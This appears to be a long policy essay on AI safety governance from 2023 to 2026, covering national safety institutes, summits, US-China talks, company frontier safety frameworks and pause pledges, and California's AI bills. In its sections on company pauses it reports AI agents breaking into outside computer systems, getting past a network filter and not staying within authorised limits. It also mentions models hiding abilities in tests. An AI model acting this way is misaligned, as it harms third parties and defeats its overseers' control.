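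The likely reasons are economic and diplomatic. Ministers wanted growth and were telling business that innovation came first. After January 2025, a law aimed at a handful of mostly American companies would also have risked a quarrel with the Trump administration. The institute may have made a bill seem less urgent, because companies were already letting it test their models.

That arrangement lasts only as long as the companies and Washington consent to it. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had earlier blocked testers outside the United States from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. That claim comes from one trade magazine, but ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*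 also describes the institute as having access "once again". The official announcement, which the Emirati news agency WAM carried as *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), says the evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. A British law could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but it could not oblige Washington to allow that access.

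Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. The difficulty is that the institute depends on companies' goodwill, which leaves it badly placed to campaign for power over them.

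On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a select committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the missing powers to enter and to stop among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a bill in the next session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training and delay or forbid a release, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. Bengio and colleagues had asked for much the same powers in 2023. The committee has taken up a large part of the original programme, including parts that ministers avoided at Bletchley, but it can only make recommendations.

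### How other governments copied the institute

By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes or something equivalent. This looks like policy diffusion, but the mechanism varied.

Learning from other governments' experience explains little of the first wave of AI safety institutes. The United States announced its institute at the same summit as Britain, and Japan followed in February 2024, before the British institute had much of a record to learn from. Governments did learn from one another later, in joint testing exercises, but by then they had already decided to set up institutes.

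Emulation fits better, because once respectable governments had institutes and those institutes had formed an international network, a country without one had nobody to send to the meetings. France and India announced theirs in January 2025. Both followed Canada in spreading the work among existing organisations, which may have been a sensible way to save money. But Singer and colleagues observe that neither country mentioned the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control, so the reason for setting up the first institutes was largely missing.

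Competition mattered mainly because governments wanted influence. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety. China was not in the institutes' network when it began, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the body that China launched in 2025 as an attempt to gain a say in international discussions. The EU came to the view partly on its own, since it was already drafting its AI Act before the Bletchley summit, and it chose the office that enforces the Act to represent it in the network.

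The resulting bodies have little in common beyond their meetings. The British and Chinese resources in the table are those Singer and colleagues reported in mid-2025.

| Body | Mandate | Resources | Access to models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and studies safeguards | £50 million a year; over 100 staff | Voluntary, often before release | None |
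| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models, develops voluntary standards, assesses foreign systems | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its old name | Voluntary agreements | None |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | More than 125 staff, across all its tasks | Can demand it | Can order changes and impose fines |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Writes guides to testing and evaluation | Sits inside an existing IT agency | No right of access | None |
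| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Represents China abroad and advises its government | No separate staff or budget | Some member institutions run their own tests | None |

Only the EU body can compel a developer to do anything. The British institute developed expertise in testing, but its government gave it no such power, so expertise and authority are now mostly held by different institutions.

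### From "safety" to "security"

The summits' names changed too. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to safety, though companies also committed there to publish frontier safety frameworks. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, said "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone gives this as the best illustration of the change. She lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible causes. Bareis and colleagues say Vance's ties to technology investors helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with that speech.

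The agenda drifted partly because the hosts changed. France wanted investment and India wanted AI for development, and neither had ever shared Britain's original focus. Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security.

A few days after Paris, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. People who define AI safety broadly lost something by this change, but those who define it narrowly lost very little. Kyle also warned at the conference that "losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems" would be catastrophic.

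The institute's publications suggest that in Britain the label changed more than the work did. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, based on two years of tests, found that the leading models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Testers had also got round the safeguards of every system they tried. The report also covered whether models can copy themselves or hide their abilities in a test, which are questions about loss of control.

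In the United States the work changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Singer and colleagues thought it kept many core functions, and it continued to test American models. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed, a small but real change in conduct. But the department also told CAISI to assess foreign rivals and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. In an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the same month, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. It also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The security tests resemble those a safety institute would run, but the department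 used the results to argue for buying American.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* suggests that the vagueness of "safety" lets groups with different aims work together, and gives chip controls as an example. "Security" does the same for a different coalition. The word probably helped both institutes survive under governments that disliked "safety", and it also made some kinds of evidence more welcome than others. A model that helps foreign hackers is plainly a security problem, but one that deceives its own developer is harder to treat as one unless, as in Britain, somebody has kept the staff who study such deception.

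### A climate panel for AI

When von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, she also proposed a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which Britain started after the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD have nominated people to its advisory panel. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences served on the panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

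Like the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report reviews evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. The important difference is who approves the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and produces cautious wording, but they can't easily disown those summaries later. Bengio's experts take comments from governments and keep the final say. They can therefore publish quickly enough to keep up with AI, but no government is committed to the report's findings.

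There is little evidence that governments have used the report. The expert group that advised California before its 2025 law on frontier AI cited it, among many other works. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that the 2026 edition highlighted China's own safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, so a government can evidently use the report to show that it is acting responsibly as well as to warn of risks. Bengio himself may have had more direct influence. In October 2024 the European Commission appointed him to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose models.

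### China's version

Chinese scientists were worrying about catastrophic risk from AI by the late 2010s, well before the Bletchley summit. In 2021 an advisory body under the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Chinese regulators had other priorities, and the safety tests required by their 2023 rules for generative AI dealt mainly with politically sensitive content.

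Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and attribute CnAISDA to a small group that was well connected at home and abroad. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, brought diplomatic experience, and Xue advised the State Council, China's cabinet. Several members of the group had signed international statements on AI risk alongside Western scientists.

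The Bletchley summit gave them a model to copy. In July 2024 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the growing network, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. That month the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of building a supervision system for AI safety, and listed it beside public dangers such as natural disasters. Several groups then bid to be the official institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. CnAISDA debuted at a side event in Paris in February 2025 as a coalition of the main contenders, so the government didn't have to choose between them.

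The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association puts "development" before "safety". Its website was only in English when Singer and colleagues looked. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called it a loose network without a secretariat. Unlike France and India, it kept the subject of catastrophic risk. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

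Chinese policy has taken up some of this. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Three months later CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on safety at the World AI Conference, and the conference released an action plan with detailed safety proposals. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in its *World AI Conference Recap* that it was unclear how the plan would be implemented. Its *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in spring 2026 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a standards group and told its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. A standard written by such a group could eventually affect developers who ignore a declaration.

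It is less clear that China's leaders share the experts' fears. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, written after a large internet conference in late 2025, concluded that experts were still driving the discussion of frontier risk there. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collected Chinese experts' warnings in July 2026. These statements show that the experts are worried, which was not really in doubt, but not that the leaders are. Singer and colleagues noted in 2025 that CnAISDA had not yet turned its standing abroad into rigorous safety tests of Chinese models at home, and that gap remains.

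### Washington and Beijing start talking

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned cooperation on AI to Trump in autumn 2025, but the American side did not acknowledge having discussed it. Eleven months later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. They had prepared for it in trade talks, where officials had also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

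The United States and China gave their AI dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House has adopted the AI safety worldview's best-known word without its meaning. Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a mind far beyond human ability, while Trump uses "super intelligence" as a grander name for AI.

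On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, it rests largely on Bessent's account, which describes the promise as covering both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence.

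Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards were a good thing but that he and Xi had not discussed what they would be, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At the regional summit the same day he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts with Xi's appeals for cooperation. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled when the leaders met. It is also unclear who would run a joint testing programme. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither country has put one institution in charge of evaluating frontier models, and that the American process begun in June 2026 is voluntary and focuses on cyber risks.

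### Did rivalry sideline the experts?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at the College of William and Mary, Kalish (2025) argues that competition between great powers explains why AI safety experts failed to gain lasting influence in either the United States or China. The thesis covers 2015 to 2024 and uses Haas's idea of the epistemic community. In Kalish's account, the experts had acquired many of the attributes such communities need, but both states pushed them aside once their advice conflicted with national power. In the United States, Biden's early interest gave way to deregulation and to deploying AI for strategic advantage. In China, ideological conformity and national security came first.

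The following year went much as Kalish would have expected. Trump revoked Biden's order, Vance dismissed safety at Paris, and CAISI began to grade Chinese models. The events of autumn 2026 fit that expectation less well, because the two governments kept talking about AI risk even though their rivalry hadn't eased. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Rivalry seems to leave room for hotlines, shared testing methods and promises about weapons, which a government can want while trying to win. It seems to leave much less room for a binding limit on development, because either side might suspect the other of evading it.

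However, the dialogue is poor evidence that the experts have recovered their influence. It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and frightened politicians may have recognized the problem without help from an epistemic community.

Rivalry has also helped the experts at times, as it did with the American chip controls. Beijing probably backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. Singer and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history than Kalish does, which is that ideas about AI safety can spread between countries when they serve national interests. The two accounts are compatible, since governments accept ideas that serve their interests but usually reject those that would slow the country down.

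Britain is a useful check on the thesis because it is not competing for AI supremacy and still passed no frontier AI law. Rivalry may have affected Britain indirectly, since it depends on American companies and on Washington's permission to test their models. But Sunak ruled out rushing to regulate in October 2023, when Washington was still friendly to AI safety, so the ordinary wish for investment must explain part of why Britain passed no law.

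## What have AI companies adopted, and have they kept to it?

Where governments have passed no law, the AI safety programme depends on what developers promise and whether they keep those promises. Several of those developers exist partly because of the AI safety worldview.

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he told Elon Musk by email that someone would almost certainly build it anyway, and that it would be better if Google did not build it first. The two men and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's 2018 charter included an early promise to stop competing with another careful project, and help it, if that project came close to AGI first. Anthropic's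 founders reasoned in much the same way in 2021, but they hoped to improve on OpenAI.

On the favourable reading, these companies let people who fear a catastrophe decide what to train and release. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

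On the other reading, the founders started the race they feared. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, but the company mostly kept its chatbots internal until ChatGPT's success made it hurry. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the people who warned most loudly about advanced AI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

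Both readings can be true, and the second is better supported for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which joined a race already under way. The benefit is harder to observe because it consists largely of decisions made in private. A founder's fears don't guarantee careful conduct. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and within months he founded xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives xAI a failing grade and reports no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team.

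### What a frontier safety framework promises

The safety-minded companies' main contribution to policy is the frontier safety framework. It specifies a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards a model with that capability needs, and what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes the version of Anthropic's safety policy adopted in May 2025. One threshold in that policy was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to protect the model against misuse and its weights against theft, to a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If Anthropic couldn't do so at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the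 same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and it would not train anything as capable in the meantime. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development.

This arrangement, like the automatic tightening that Bengio and colleagues proposed, suits people who disagree about how near the danger is. A company that expects no dangerous model for decades gives up little by signing, which probably helps explain why frameworks spread so fast.

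Frameworks have changed some of what companies do. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. But eight days earlier it had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to stop theft by the most sophisticated insiders.

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Four more have since joined them, and by December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents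 that METR doesn't count. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitment.

The companies' promises to stop were weaker than the number of published frameworks suggests. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All 12 allowed the company to revise the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Google DeepMind can treat its security as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company did this, standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

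### Three sets of marks

Researchers have tried to measure how well companies keep their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight promises that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023 and nine more companies made later. The promises included testing by outsiders, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the 12 published frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices more generally.

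| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Public evidence that 16 companies kept the White House commitments | The text of 12 frameworks | Nine companies' policies, disclosures and record |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | Letter grades, informed by 37 indicators |
| Evidence from | Up to the end of 2024 | 2025 | Up to 3 June 2026 |
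| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) | D− (median) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring whether companies kept a promise, though they counted only what each company had published about itself. A firm that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights, and some of them may have good security. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, since 11 companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.

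Some of the high marks mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such models. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. That commitment arguably mattered most to the AI safety programme, because it would let a government learn of a danger before the public did.

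The early signatories scored an average of 69 per cent, and those that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the gap mostly reflects which companies chose to sign early. Nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, so we can't tell from the scores how much the promises changed their behaviour.

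Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and the low marks they gave partly reflect a demanding comparison with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. They calculated that a company copying the best existing clause on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could have improved a good deal without inventing anything. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Stelling worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The team discloses this and publishes its reasons for each score, so readers can check whether it was generous to G42.

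A company can get good marks for a framework it ignores. xAI promised to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Its draft framework also set specific limits for hacking ability, which Grok 4 exceeded, and the final version omitted those limits. A company can also get credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect this, because they checked whether commitments were present, not whether they were any good.

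The Future of Life Institute's grades draw on more kinds of evidence, including incidents and a company survey, but they depend more on the graders' judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders share the institute's fears about advanced AI. Those fears might make the grades harsh, and no company got more than a D+ for its plans to control future systems. They are less likely to explain how the companies rank, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which come top here along with Google DeepMind, also lead the other two assessments.

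The total score can also hide an important change. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the summer 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, although it had dropped its promise to pause in between. The indicators had also changed a little.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise. Semafor reported that month that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

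Anthropic used the familiar argument for staying ahead, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. People who accepted the argument for staying ahead in 2021 have little reason to reject it now, but those who want a halt will see a company that promised to stop and then withdrew the promise as stopping came closer to requiring a sacrifice.

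In a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider says that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic had allowed for lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. So the old pledge was less absolute than many people believed. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nonetheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. They have a point even if the policy's terms allowed the change, since the pledge was valuable mainly because employees, officials and rivals expected Anthropic to keep it even when doing so put the company at a disadvantage.

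In exchange, Anthropic offered more disclosure. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. This could help a regulator more than a vague promise would. But reporting a danger doesn't oblige the company to act on it, and the policy has been unstable, with Anthropic revising it four more times by 8 July.

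The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework already let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If every company may loosen its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

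Mengesha describes experiments on climate cooperation that help to explain the retreat. When players don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they stop contributing, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player doubts that the others will do their part. AI companies are in a similar position, since they disagree about which capability would be too dangerous and don't know what their rivals would do on reaching it. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file their planned responses to particular emergencies. They might forfeit a bond if they did nothing when the emergency came, which would make a promise to stop somewhat more believable.

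The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic did keep two narrower limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But when reporters later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Companies may find it hard to enforce limits when they can't see how customers use their models.

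### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic gave up its pledge, both it and OpenAI were pausing.

On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it announced that it had also halted some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. This followed the discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended outside hacking evaluations and paused its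 riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, when it said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

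Incidents explain most of this better than frameworks do. A framework is supposed to stop a company when a test reveals a danger, but in most of these cases the company stopped after its systems had already accessed computers they should not have. Anthropic paused even though its policy no longer contained the general promise to do so. Commercial caution probably contributed too, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems faces lawsuits and angry customers regardless of its safety policy.

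The early August suspension is the strongest case for the frameworks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model may be Critical, and the company restricted work on Astra when it could not rule that out. But the alarm over Hugging Face came first, so it is hard to say how strictly OpenAI would have applied the rule without it. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, with a public version that refused advanced hacking requests. The framework allows this. A model can therefore reach the highest danger level and still be released in restricted form after a short delay, though an outsider might have expected a long stop.

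The shelved release looks most like the system working as intended, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model. But the fault fell outside the three categories that had formal thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself), so the company seems to have used judgement that its written rule didn't require. Years of hiring safety staff and building tests may have made that judgement possible, which would be an indirect effect of the AI safety worldview.

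These pauses were costly, but each was short or covered only part of a company's work. They don't show that a company would stay stopped for a year while a rival caught up. In June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its public release, citing national security, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Because the government ordered that suspension, Anthropic did not have to decide how much delay it could accept.

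### A call to slow down

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the three offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

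Amodei went a little further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was beginning to help improve itself across the industry, and he asked for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to do the same. Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

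Of the three, Anthropic acted alone only on the evaluators, which need no agreement with rivals. The offer is still substantial, because an evaluator inside a company could see training runs and failed safeguards that never appear in published reports and that Wang and colleagues could not see. Its value depends largely on whether evaluators may publish their findings without the company's permission, which no framework promised when Stelling and colleagues checked. Coordinating the pace would be harder. Agreements between rivals to hold back products generally raise concerns under competition law, so companies would probably need a government to approve one.

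On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it has no legal force.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for an auditor. Wang and colleagues had complained that nobody set up a way to check those earlier commitments. The accord would also fill gaps that Stelling and colleagues found: seven of the 12 frameworks made no provision for internal audit, and few described a board committee that oversees risk. But Wang and colleagues also asked for precise promises and for evidence that the public can verify, and an auditor who reports only to the company would provide neither.

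The first visible step after the signing came on 4 October, when Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The appointment assigns an official to the subject, but it does not show that any company has changed anything. The evaluators and auditors will have affected conduct when a company delays or alters a model because of their findings.

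### Is this regulatory capture?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies' interest in safety is self-serving. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a case as capture only if industry influenced the rule and the public is worse off for it. A good rule that a company persuaded a government to adopt doesn't qualify, and neither does a bad rule that a government wrote without industry influence.

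Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American policy experts in government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts said that industry sets the agenda by influencing which problems officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and control of the information that reaches policymakers in nine. Officials' respect for the companies' status and industry influence through the media each came up in seven.

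These numbers reflect what informed people had noticed and don't measure how often any of it worked. The interviewer gave each expert a table of possible channels, which probably reminded them of some. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which has ties to the movement, so the study is not entirely an outsider's view.

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, and most worried more about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones. The usual accusation against AI safety is instead that strict rules would protect the companies already in the lead, as Raji said of licensing. Mistral made a milder version of this accusation to Axios in 2026, when it objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

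The frameworks fit the experts' fear better than the usual accusation. Companies wrote them, and legislators in California and elsewhere later required companies to have them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain, which gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely. Legislators who rely on these frameworks also let the industry decide much of what the law requires. That may be sensible while only the companies know how to test these models, but it becomes harder to defend as government institutes learn how.

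There is also evidence against capture. Anthropic supported California's law in 2025, and Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. Companies that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for it, and the pauses show that they sometimes accept costs. But support for binding rules counts only against the theory that companies want weak regulation. Under the older theory, established companies are the ones that ask for rules. A national law could also override stricter state laws, so a company might support one to face fewer requirements.

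The specific measures a company supports are therefore more revealing than its general support for regulation. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their positions on legislation. GovAI's 2023 survey had found some signs of a similar reluctance among company employees.

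## How much of the programme survived in law?

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill to cover most of the AI safety programme. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws that rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act left out SB 1047's provisions for stopping a dangerous model. A bill in Congress would restore some of these provisions, and the European Union already has its own version of them.

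### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the whole system down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature's summary, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), also lists an outside auditor for each developer, a state board to set auditing standards, and a requirement that owners of large computing clusters check whether customers were training such models. If a model killed people or damaged property, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

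In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a system was used for something risky. He also wanted rules based on better evidence, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

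Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a second size test, applying most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The governor's own experts had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. So the objection about size can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The bills differ more in what they require covered companies to do.

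### What SB 53 requires, and what it lost

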